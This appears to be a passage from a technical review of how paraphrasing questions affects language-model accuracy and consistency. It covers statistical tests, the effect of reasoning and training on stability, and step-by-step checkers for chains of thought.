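One theorem is that if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o paraphrased this as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each", which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Models that answered "false" were right, but the answer key listed "true". Of 15 paraphrases that varied the connecting words in this way, seven contained the same kind of error.

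Thomas and Thomas look for these errors by comparing models. They flag a paraphrase if at least six of nine models get it wrong after getting the original right, or at least three when there are only four models. They also applied the rule to MathCheck, an existing benchmark of reworded maths problems, and flagged four of its 129 groups of questions. Removing those four changed the ranking:

| Model | Correct on both wordings, all 129 groups | After removing four groups |
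|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

The change looks larger than it is. Before the removal, the percentages corresponded to 123, 122, 121 and 120 groups, so each model was only one group ahead of the next. GPT-4o had answered three of the flagged groups correctly, and the other models had answered none of them correctly.

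The rule is also biased against any model that correctly answers a paraphrase most models fail, because it removes that paraphrase. That is fair if the paraphrase is wrong, but the rule also removes paraphrases that are only difficult. In one flagged group, the paraphrase had changed 0.5 hours to 30 minutes, and all four models answered 2,100 instead of 35. The paraphrase may have been unclear about the unit, or the models may have failed to convert minutes to hours.

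The rule also misses errors that don't affect the models' answers. When Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck groups by hand, they found four faulty paraphrases, none of which the rule had flagged. One replaced "four times as old" with "four times more", which strictly means five times, but the models still gave the expected answer. Comparing models is an easy way to find paraphrases worth inspecting, but someone still has to read them.

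A paraphrase can also make a question easier without changing its meaning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may happen when a language model writes the paraphrases, because it tends to standardise the language. A test that uses only model-written paraphrases could underestimate the effect of the more varied wording that people use.

### When difficulty looks like inconsistency

A model is less likely to answer a question correctly in every wording than in any one wording, even if the wording has no effect. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly each time and its errors are independent, its chance of answering all six wordings of a question correctly is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 96% accuracy, the chance is 78%. A 6-point difference in accuracy becomes a 25-point difference in apparent consistency.

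This explains much of a result in *FormInv*. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 86% and got every wording right for 50% of theorems. DeepSeek V3 had an accuracy of 96.4% and got every wording right for 82%. Raising the accuracies to the sixth power predicts about 40% and 80%, so the difference in accuracy would be enough to produce a larger gap than the one observed. Both models did better than predicted because their errors weren't independent. A model that failed one wording of a theorem was more likely to fail another, which left more theorems without any errors.

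To control for difficulty, Thomas and Thomas define the Conditional Inconsistency Rate. Among the theorems a model gets right in the original wording, this is the share it gets wrong in at least one valid paraphrase. In the example table, the model got A and B right in the original wording but failed one paraphrase of B, so the rate is 50%.

Comparing models on the same theorems also keeps differences between theorems from affecting the rates. All nine models got the same 43 theorems right in the original wording, and on these the rate ranged from 5% for DeepSeek V3 to 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a larger set, with 84 theorems that every model got right, the rates for these two models were 10% and 42%.

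The objection about multiplying probabilities still applies to this measure, although Thomas and Thomas argue otherwise. The measure ensures that the model can answer the original question, but the probabilities of answering each paraphrase correctly still multiply. A model with an independent 10% chance of failing each of six paraphrases would have a rate of 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. So rates are comparable only between tests with the same number of paraphrases, and a high rate may reflect occasional errors rather than wordings that reliably mislead the model.

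Repeated runs can separate these possibilities. Thomas and Thomas ran each item eight times with some randomness, and counted a paraphrase as a systematic failure only if the model got it right in at most two of the eight runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a systematic failure on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, or 37.5% counting less consistent failures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Most failures were therefore reproducible. With about 50 theorems, most differences between the other models were too small to establish, but Haiku's higher rate was clear.

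### When the model would have changed its answer anyway

Even a question that a model usually answers correctly can seem sensitive to wording if the test runs each wording only once. Suppose the test uses five wordings and the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly whatever the wording. The chance that all five answers are correct is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. In the remaining 67% of cases, the results will be mixed and the model's accuracy will appear to depend on the wording.

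Researchers can easily attribute changes in a model's answers to the wrong cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% may not reflect bias. The 14.1% also needs to be compared with repeated runs of the unchanged questions before anyone can attribute it to the paraphrasing.

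With repeated runs, the variance splits into three parts. Let pᵢⱼ be the model's chance of answering wording j of question i correctly:

> total = variance of pᵢ between questions + average variance of pᵢⱼ between wordings of a question + average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

The last term is the variation between runs of a single wording. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in every wording, the wording variance is 0 and the run variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it always answers another question correctly in four wordings and always incorrectly in a fifth, the average is also 80%, but the wording variance is 0.16 and the run variance is 0. With one run per wording, the two questions can give identical results. Romanou and colleagues used one run per wording, so they describe their wording variance as an upper bound.

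The success rates from a limited number of runs will differ a little even when the true chances are equal, so the estimate has to subtract that difference. With n runs per wording, it is

> wording variance ≈ S² − average of r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

where r is the observed success rate for a wording, and S² is the variance of those rates (dividing by the number of wordings minus one). Suppose that in ten runs of each wording, a model gets question X right 9, 8, 7, 8 and 8 times, and question Y right 10, 10, 9, 10 and 1 times. Both averages are 80%. For X, the estimate is 0.005 − 0.017 = −0.012. A true variance can't be negative, so there is no sign of a wording effect. For Y, the estimate is 0.155 − 0.004 = 0.151, and the last wording clearly causes trouble.

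Bellibatlu and colleagues use a simpler comparison that needs only four runs per item, two with one wording and two with another. They subtract the agreement between repeated runs from the agreement between wordings, and treat the drop as the effect of rewording.

This subtraction can make a noisy model look stable. Suppose a judge always gives the same yes-or-no verdict in a single wording but changes its verdict on 20% of items when the wording changes. Agreement drops from 100% between repeated runs to 80% between wordings, a difference of 20 points. If coin tosses replace a random half of all its verdicts, agreement falls to 62.5% between repeated runs and 57.5% between wordings. The difference is then only 5 points, although the judge is no less sensitive to wording than before. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference when a judge's repeated runs agree less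 than 90% of the time.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. If a rewording lowers the probability of "true" from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer changes even though the probability barely moved. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer stays the same and the much larger effect goes unnoticed. Messing also cites a study in which accuracy at temperature zero varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, because of differences in computing infrastructure.

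When a model chooses from a short list and its probabilities are available, researchers can compare the probabilities directly. Yang and colleagues do this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The divergence detected differences far more reliably than flip rates did. If a model writes a long chain of thought first, the probabilities at the end depend on the chain it wrote, so researchers still need to run it repeatedly.

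### Tests of significance

McNemar's test compares two wordings across the same set of questions. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right in the original wording and wrong in the new one, and c the number that change the other way. The test statistic is

> χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 130 out of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 70 change from wrong to right, the statistic is 60²/200 = 18, which is strong evidence that the new wording lowers accuracy. If 100 answers change in each direction, the statistic is 0, even though the model switched between right and wrong on a fifth of the questions. The test can therefore detect that one wording is harder than another, but not changes that cancel out.

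Cochran's Q extends the test to three or more wordings. With k wordings, let Cⱼ be the number of correct answers in column j, C̄ the average of the column totals, and Rᵢ the number of correct answers in row i. Then

> Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(Cⱼ − C̄)² ÷ (kΣRᵢ − ΣRᵢ²)

In the example table, the column totals are 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3, and the row totals are 5, 4, 2 and 0. This gives Q = 20 × 2.8 ÷ (55 − 45) = 5.6. The threshold for five wordings is 9.49, so the result isn't significant, even though wording accounts for 40% of the variance. (Four questions are too few for the threshold to be accurate anyway.)

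Like McNemar's test, Cochran's Q detects only differences in overall difficulty between wordings. It also requires each column to contain the same wording for every question, as when all questions share the same set of instructions. If each question has its own paraphrases, their order is arbitrary, and reordering them can change Q.

Thomas and Thomas propose applying Cochran's Q to each theorem separately, although they don't report doing so. This would require repeated runs of each wording. With only one run, Q is always k − 1 for a question with at least one correct and one wrong answer. In the example, questions B and C both have Q = 4, although the model failed one wording of B and three of C.

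If each wording is run several times, a shuffle test can detect instability even when the flips cancel out. The test randomly reassigns each question's runs among its wordings, recomputes the average wording variance, and repeats this many times. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the answers vary between wordings by more than chance would explain. Because runs are shuffled only within each question, the test also works for question-specific paraphrases.

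Yang and colleagues use a different method, the bootstrap, to compare two flip rates. They draw 1,000 new sets of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference between the rates for each new set. The p-value is the share of these sets in which the difference is zero or negative. The same method could test for a wording effect by comparing the flip rate between wordings with the flip rate between repeated runs of one wording.

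### How many questions, wordings and runs

The best way to divide a limited number of runs depends on the aim. Messing gives a formula for the uncertainty of a model's average accuracy. For a single model at fixed settings, a simplified version is

> variance of the average = V(question)/N + V(wording)/k + V(interaction)/(Nk) + V(run)/(NkR)

for N questions, k shared instructions and R runs of each combination. Adding questions doesn't reduce the second term. As an illustration, take the variances from the example table: 0.1475 for questions, 0.035 for instructions, and 0.065 for the interaction and run noise combined. Asking 1,000 questions with one instruction gives a standard error of 0.19, because the choice of instruction could have shifted the whole result. A calculation that ignored wording would report 0.016. Asking 200 questions with five instructions takes the same number of runs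 and lowers the true standard error to 0.09.

The example exaggerates the effect of instructions. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, Messing found that average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and most of the uncertainty came from the choice of questions. Adding questions was therefore the best way to reduce uncertainty until the set ran out, and adding prompts was best after that. Running each question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot study.

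That advice applies to estimating average accuracy. Measuring paraphrase sensitivity requires repeated runs, because without them the run noise counts as a wording effect. Averaging over runs reduces the noise from a model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Asking the same questions in every comparison helps with the second kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing the results by question and averaging over runs reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Results from two wordings given to the same model can be paired in the same way.

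Small sets of questions also make it hard to identify the best wording. According to simulations by Thomas and Thomas, the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording is uncertain by about ±12 percentage points with 50 questions and about ±6 with 200. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 instructions on five random samples of 200 grade-school maths problems. For each of the three small models tested, three different instructions ranked first across the five samples.

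## How much answers change with wording, and what reasoning does to it

Rewording a question can change a model's answer by changing the first steps of its chain of thought. In the original pens problem, Maya paid 20 dollars "for some pens and a notebook". In the rewording, she bought a notebook for 5 dollars and "spent the rest" on pens, which suggests subtraction. The rewording might therefore lead a model to start with 20 − 5 more often, rather than dividing 20 by 3.

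Suppose a model makes a good start 90% of the time in one wording and 70% of the time in another. If it reaches the right answer in 95% of chains that start well but only 10% of those that start badly, its accuracy is 86.5% in the first wording and 69.5% in the second. If it usually notices a bad start, and still reaches the right answer in 80% of those chains, the figures are 93.5% and 90.5%. In general,

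> difference in accuracy = difference in good starts × (success after a good start − success after a bad start)

A long chain can shrink the part in brackets, because the model has more chances to correct a mistake. But each extra step is another place where the wording can change the continuation, and a chain that starts badly may reach its length limit before it recovers.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that equivalent questions trigger different patterns of attention, so a model retrieves a fact under one wording but not another, though they didn't test this explanation.

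### Changed numbers and added clauses

Some of the best-known evidence comes from tests that changed more than the wording. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, varied details such as the numbers in grade-school math problems, and in some versions added an irrelevant clause. Accuracy varied considerably across the versions.

Neither change is a paraphrase. If pens cost 7 dollars and Maya pays 159, the method is the same as before, but the arithmetic is harder. If the question adds that two of the pens were shorter than the others, a reader might assume that this matters, because word problems rarely include useless facts. A model that subtracts the short pens has still relied on a premise the question doesn't support, but that is a different failure from sensitivity to wording. Scores on several small sets of problems would also differ even if the changes had no effect,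 because at 90% accuracy a score on 100 problems has a standard error of 3 points.

The Alice in Wonderland problem avoids the first objection by using only small numbers. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested four versions with different values of N and M, none above 7. They ran each one 60 times on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference. The models didn't have this trouble with easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. Early reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did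 better on average, but their results still varied a lot between versions.

This is good evidence that those models didn't apply one method consistently, but it doesn't show how they handle paraphrases, because the wording stayed the same. Changing the numbers can also hide a mistake. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, a model that wrongly reports the number of brothers still gives the right answer, 3. A famous puzzle becomes less useful as a test once it enters training data. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect this had already happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better on older versions of the problem than on newer ones.

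### Small changes in accuracy, larger changes in answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on true paraphrases. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and two sets of factual questions: SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was 7.3 points.

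Individual results changed more. For up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across wordings. The highest figures came from very small models. For Qwen3 1.7B, the two results differed on 23.1% of TruthfulQA questions, although the majority results were right exactly as often as the original ones. For GPT-4.1, the figure ranged from 3.1% on GSM8K to 13.9% on SimpleQA.

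On the factual questions, the researchers counted results as correct, wrong or declined, so a result could change without either answer being correct. Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1% of SimpleQA questions right, but its result changed on 21.8% of the questions. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, so the wording influenced whether the model declined or made something up.

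When GSM8K problems were reworded, GPT-3.5 failed about 52 that it had solved in the original wording but solved about 66 that it had failed, going by majority results. This is also evidence against the popular explanation that models have memorised benchmark questions and fail when the words are unfamiliar, because memorisation could explain the losses but not the gains.

Some of the apparent sensitivity on GSM8K probably came from faulty paraphrases. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points in all 13 models, and the size of the drop had little relation to how capable the model was. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they saw, so a few percent of the paraphrases may have changed the problem, which would be enough to explain much of the drop.

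A stricter check supports this. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the share of changed results fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3 0.6B it rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. The instability of the small models therefore looks real, while up to half of the much smaller figure for the stronger models may come from bad paraphrases. (The stricter check may also have removed some valid but difficult ones.)

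### Paraphrases compared with typos

Romanou and colleagues compared paraphrasing with other changes to the prompt, using six sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o paraphrased each question in three ways, by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure or rewriting it freely. For the typos, a program gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled. These are the changes in average accuracy, in percentage points:

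| Model | Typos | Worst of the three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −4.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −9.3 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −9.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −7.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.3 | +1.8 |

For most models, paraphrases did little harm compared with typos, and Llama 3.1 8B did better on the paraphrases. The results changed when the prompt included worked examples. Llama 3.1 70B gained about 2 points from paraphrasing without examples but lost 3 to 4 points with them.

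GPT-5 is the exception, but its loss may have little to do with paraphrasing. Every change except padding the prompt with extra characters lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, and even adding a persona lowered it by 4. The loss from paraphrasing also varied widely between question sets, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the result may not apply to the model at its usual settings.

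As in Faghih and colleagues' tests, many more individual answers may have changed than these averages suggest.

### When longer reasoning helps

Qwen3 models can run with or without a long chain of thought, which Qwen calls thinking. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes both ways. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the original result differed from the majority result, first without thinking and then with it:

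| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 |

Thinking made every model more stable on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, but it made four of the six less stable on SimpleQA. This is probably because a model can recheck a calculation but can't work out an obscure fact it never learned by reasoning for longer. Even the 32-billion-parameter model got only about 4% of SimpleQA questions right. After reasoning at length about a fact it doesn't know, a model can either guess or decline to answer, and the wording may affect which it does.

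The comparison isn't exact, because the figures with thinking cover fewer questions (for the largest model on TruthfulQA, 275 instead of 388). The smallest model's figure jumped on SimpleQA because, without thinking, the model declined 90% of the questions whatever the wording, which left little room for change.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the difficulty as well as the wording. Their puzzles describe people in a line, with premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They also wrote an equivalent version of each puzzle, which used premises such as "Bob is behind Amy" and put the names and premises in a new order. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people.

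On puzzles with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the originals right. Among pairs with two readable answers, it got both versions right in 56.8% and exactly one right in 32.7%. Reordering the premises alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Across all lengths, rewriting every premise as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and agreement between versions by a further 12.4 points. The reordered puzzles also roughly control for random variation between runs, so most of that further drop probably came from the rewriting.

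GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when the premises used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind". It answered yes to 78% of the "left" and "right" questions, although the correct answer was yes for only half.

More reasoning removed most of the difference between versions for GPT-5.4, up to 1,024 people:

| Reasoning effort | Correct, original | Correct, rewritten | Same answer to both | Average reasoning tokens, original / rewritten |
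|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 1,014 / 1,545 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,641 / 2,718 |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2,052 / 3,455 |

The rewritten puzzles took 50 to 70% more reasoning tokens. The model handled the new wording by reasoning longer, which can become a problem when tokens are limited. Qwen3.5-27B, limited to 24,000 tokens per answer, was nearly perfect on both versions when it finished. But when Jiang and Zhai counted unfinished answers as wrong, it scored 87.0% on the original puzzles and 79.1% on the rewritten ones.

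In a separate test with 2,048 people in the line, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94% of the original puzzles right but only 65% of the rewritten ones, and it didn't run out of tokens. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the puzzles in that test, so the extra length may not be the cause. The puzzles are a limited test of long reasoning because each question is about the two ends of the line, and a person at an end appears in only one premise. If that premise puts Amy in front of someone, she must be at the front, and the model can ignore the other premises.

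Chain-of-thought prompting helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly when Romanou and colleagues damaged the text of the question. They tested typos, extra spaces and missing small words such as "of" and "to", but not paraphrases. Accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21% without a chain of thought and from 93.02% to 90.64% with one, so the loss shrank by about 15%, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The difference is statistically significant because the test covered tens of thousands of questions, but it is very small in practice. A GPT-5 judge also rated the reasoning as worse when the question contained errors, and higher-rated reasoning went with higher accuracy. This fits the idea that a chain of thought can't repair much if the damage affects its own steps.

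### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that models often reason without being asked, although comparisons like this one assume they don't. They told 29 open models, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off, to give only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the answers were still longer than 16 tokens, and the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Some of these only restated the question or added other text, but a language model acting as judge found at least one real reasoning step in 63% of the long answers.

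For comparison, the researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening of each answer themselves and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. On MATH-500 problems where a model had given a long answer to the ordinary request, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for answers after a requested chain of thought. The long answers therefore got much of the benefit of a chain of thought.

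The choice of baseline can make chain-of-thought prompting look almost useless for a strong model. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 from chain-of-thought prompting compared with asking it to answer directly, and 16.0 points compared with forcing it to.

The wording of the request for a bare answer affects how often models reason. Every answer on GSM8K was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when working was forbidden "under any circumstances". Average accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all the wordings tested. Accuracy on requested answers rose with the share of long answers in each of the 13 models whose share on GSM8K varied by at least 20 points.

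As a result, rewording this one sentence could change the conclusion about which models benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. Switching between two wordings reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, but only 1% with forced answers. Switching to a prompt template with different phrasing and layout reversed 4 to 8% of pairs across three benchmarks.

Unrequested reasoning may also affect the studies of paraphrasing and typos. Romanou and colleagues' standard prompt for multiple-choice questions allowed models to reason before answering. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out steps in the condition without chain-of-thought prompting, the 0.41-point difference understates the effect of reasoning. The Qwen3 models probably wrote some working on GSM8K even with thinking off, since the larger ones solved well over 90% of the problems. For maths, the Qwen3 table therefore probably compares short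 chains with long ones.

### The effect of training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, compared models before and after the training that teaches them to reason. They took 100 competition problems, paraphrased each one three times and let each model try every paraphrase 16 times. A paraphrase counted as solved if at least one of the 16 attempts was right. Their measure of fragility is

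> fragility = (problems solved in at least one paraphrase − problems solved in all three) ÷ problems solved in at least one paraphrase

The middle column gives each model's fragility after the team trained it to imitate worked solutions. The last column gives the fragility of the versions the developers released, which had their own training.

| Model | Base model | After imitation | Developer's version |
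|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 77% | 54% | 56% |

The Qwen developers first trained their smaller models to imitate solutions by larger models. Then they had the smaller models write their own solutions and trained them to match the larger models' probabilities for each token. DeepSeek's model, trained with reinforcement learning after imitation, was no less fragile than the one Li and colleagues trained by imitation alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it leaves out DeepSeek's own imitation-trained model, from which the reinforcement learning started.

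Like the consistency measures discussed earlier, fragility depends on difficulty. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whatever the wording. Its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 56%. With 16 attempts at each of three paraphrases, it will solve at least one paraphrase 91% of the time and all three 18% of the time, which gives a fragility of 81%. If its chance per attempt rises to 20%, fragility falls to 8%, even though wording has no effect in either case. Much of the improvement in the Qwen models may therefore come from solving the problems more often, which is still useful but doesn't show that training made them less sensitive to wording.

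Jiang and Zhai avoided part of this problem by training a model on some relations and testing it on others. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles that didn't use "in front of" or "behind". Training it to imitate correct answers brought it to 100% on the relations in the training data. On the "in front of" puzzles, it gave the same answer to both versions 57 to 58% of the time, about as often as before training. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers hardly helped.

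Reinforcement learning worked better. For each sampled answer, the reward was

> r = c + ½b

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and b is a bonus for agreeing with the answers to other versions of the same puzzle. Accuracy on the "in front of" puzzles rose from 55.6% to 81.2% in the original version and from 53.3% to 75.1% in the rewritten one, and agreement rose from 57.3% to 73.3%. Even so, on lines of 256 people or more, the two versions agreed less often than they would have by chance. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, and the figures are for the better of two reinforcement learning runs, so this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is better in general.

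### Using paraphrases to improve an answer

If a model gives the right answer to only some wordings of a question, asking it in several wordings might help. The simplest method is to give the model each paraphrase separately and take a majority vote. Faghih and colleagues found no general gain from this. When they used only the paraphrases that GPT-5 had also accepted, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K for seven of the 13 models and lowered it for six. GPT-3.5 gained the most, at 4.4 points.

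Faghih and colleagues also tried a method without a vote. The model writes several paraphrases of the question, reads them together with the original and gives a single answer. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. Faghih and colleagues describe the method as a way to recover knowledge that the original wording did not bring out.

But most of the models also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. These are the results for four of the seven, as percentages of all questions:

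| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |

After writing paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra correct one, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 is the most likely to have really improved, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong ones barely changed. Only GPT-4o's share of correct answers fell, but it also attempted fewer questions, and its accuracy on those rose from 45% to 49%. Writing paraphrases seems mainly to have made most of the other models guess more.

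Another option is to check the answer and try again if it fails. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, built a system that translates a problem and a model's proposed answer into Lean, then searches for a proof that a computer can verify. If the proof fails because of a mathematical mistake, the model has to solve the problem again. The team tested it on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, in both the original wording and a paraphrase:

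| Model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B alone | 27/30 | 26/30 |
| K2-Horizon-7B alone | 24/30 | 21/30 |
| Either model with MAGENTA | 30/30 | 30/30 |

With 30 problems, the larger model's loss of 3.3 percentage points is one problem, and the smaller model's loss of 10 points is three. Even if no problem changed in the smaller model's favour, a difference of three could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The perfect scores with MAGENTA are more impressive, but with so few problems, the failure rate on paraphrases could still be as high as about 10%. The system also allows repeated attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs rather than from trying again.

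## Checking a chain step by step

Here is a chain of thought for the complete pens problem that reaches the right answer:

> The notebook costs 5 dollars, so the pens cost 20 − 5 = 10 dollars together. Each pen costs 2 dollars, and 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Maya bought 5 pens.

The subtraction is wrong, since 20 − 5 is 15, and the price of a pen in the question is 3 dollars, not 2. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is still correct. Correcting only the subtraction would give 7.5 pens, and correcting only the price would give 3⅓. A grader that checks only the final answer would therefore score the chain with both errors higher than a chain with just one of them.

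Checking each step would expose both errors if the checker is good enough. A language model can check any argument but may miss a gap in it, while a proof checker rejects any proof with a gap but works only on formal proofs.

### Judges and process reward models

The simplest checker is a judge, a language model that reads the chain and assesses each step. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes judges that label every step correct or incorrect, and others that write a short rationale before each label. A process reward model is trained to assess steps, and usually gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives a grade for the whole chain, so a chain with step scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 gets about 0.34.

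The training labels affect which errors such a model can catch. Human labels are expensive, so some developers produce labels automatically by having a language model finish the chain many times from a given step and counting the step as good if most attempts reach the right answer. This can reward an invented premise that happens to lead to the right answer. In the shortened pens problem, for example, a step that invents a 5-dollar notebook would count as good because nearly every continuation from it will match the answer key.

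A judge's instructions matter too. Under the prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the judge must check that a proof uses each cited result within its valid scope. The judge may forgive a slip that a careful reader could fix immediately, but must reject the proof if the fix would need a new assumption. This is a sensible rule for invented premises, because nothing in the shortened problem can justify "the notebook costs 2 dollars".

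An error can begin earlier than the step that looks wrong. Suppose a chain for the complete problem sets up the equation 3n + 5n = 20, simplifies it to 8n = 20 and concludes that Maya bought 2.5 pens. A judge may accept the equation and object only to the half pen, although the division was correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose testing whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step supports the next one. If a step passes only the first test, their method splits that part of the chain into smaller steps and checks it again, then compares the possible origins of the error. The recheck is needed because a step often relies on something earlier than the step just before it, which can make a good chain look faulty.

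Checkers may also be sensitive to wording. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests whether a process reward model's scores stay the same when the text changes in ways that don't affect its correctness.

### PRMBench by type of error

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 25 checkers on 6,216 maths solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. They had GPT-4o insert eight types of error into correct solutions. Volunteers reviewed a tenth of the results and judged that over 92% of the changes were correctly made. The score combines how well a checker recognises correct steps with how well it recognises faulty ones, and random guessing gets 50.

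| Type of error | Average of 14 process reward models | Best checker | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular logic | 52.9 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing prerequisite | 54.4 | 63.3 | 81.6 |
| Theory that doesn't apply here | 56.3 | 73.8 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 72.3 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| Statement contrary to fact | 61.5 | 74.5 | 84.8 |
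| False statement made with confidence | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

The best scores for circular logic and missing prerequisites were lower than those for any other type of error, probably because every sentence in such a chain can be true. A checker that only looks for false statements would miss these errors. It also has to detect when a claim is repeated or missing.

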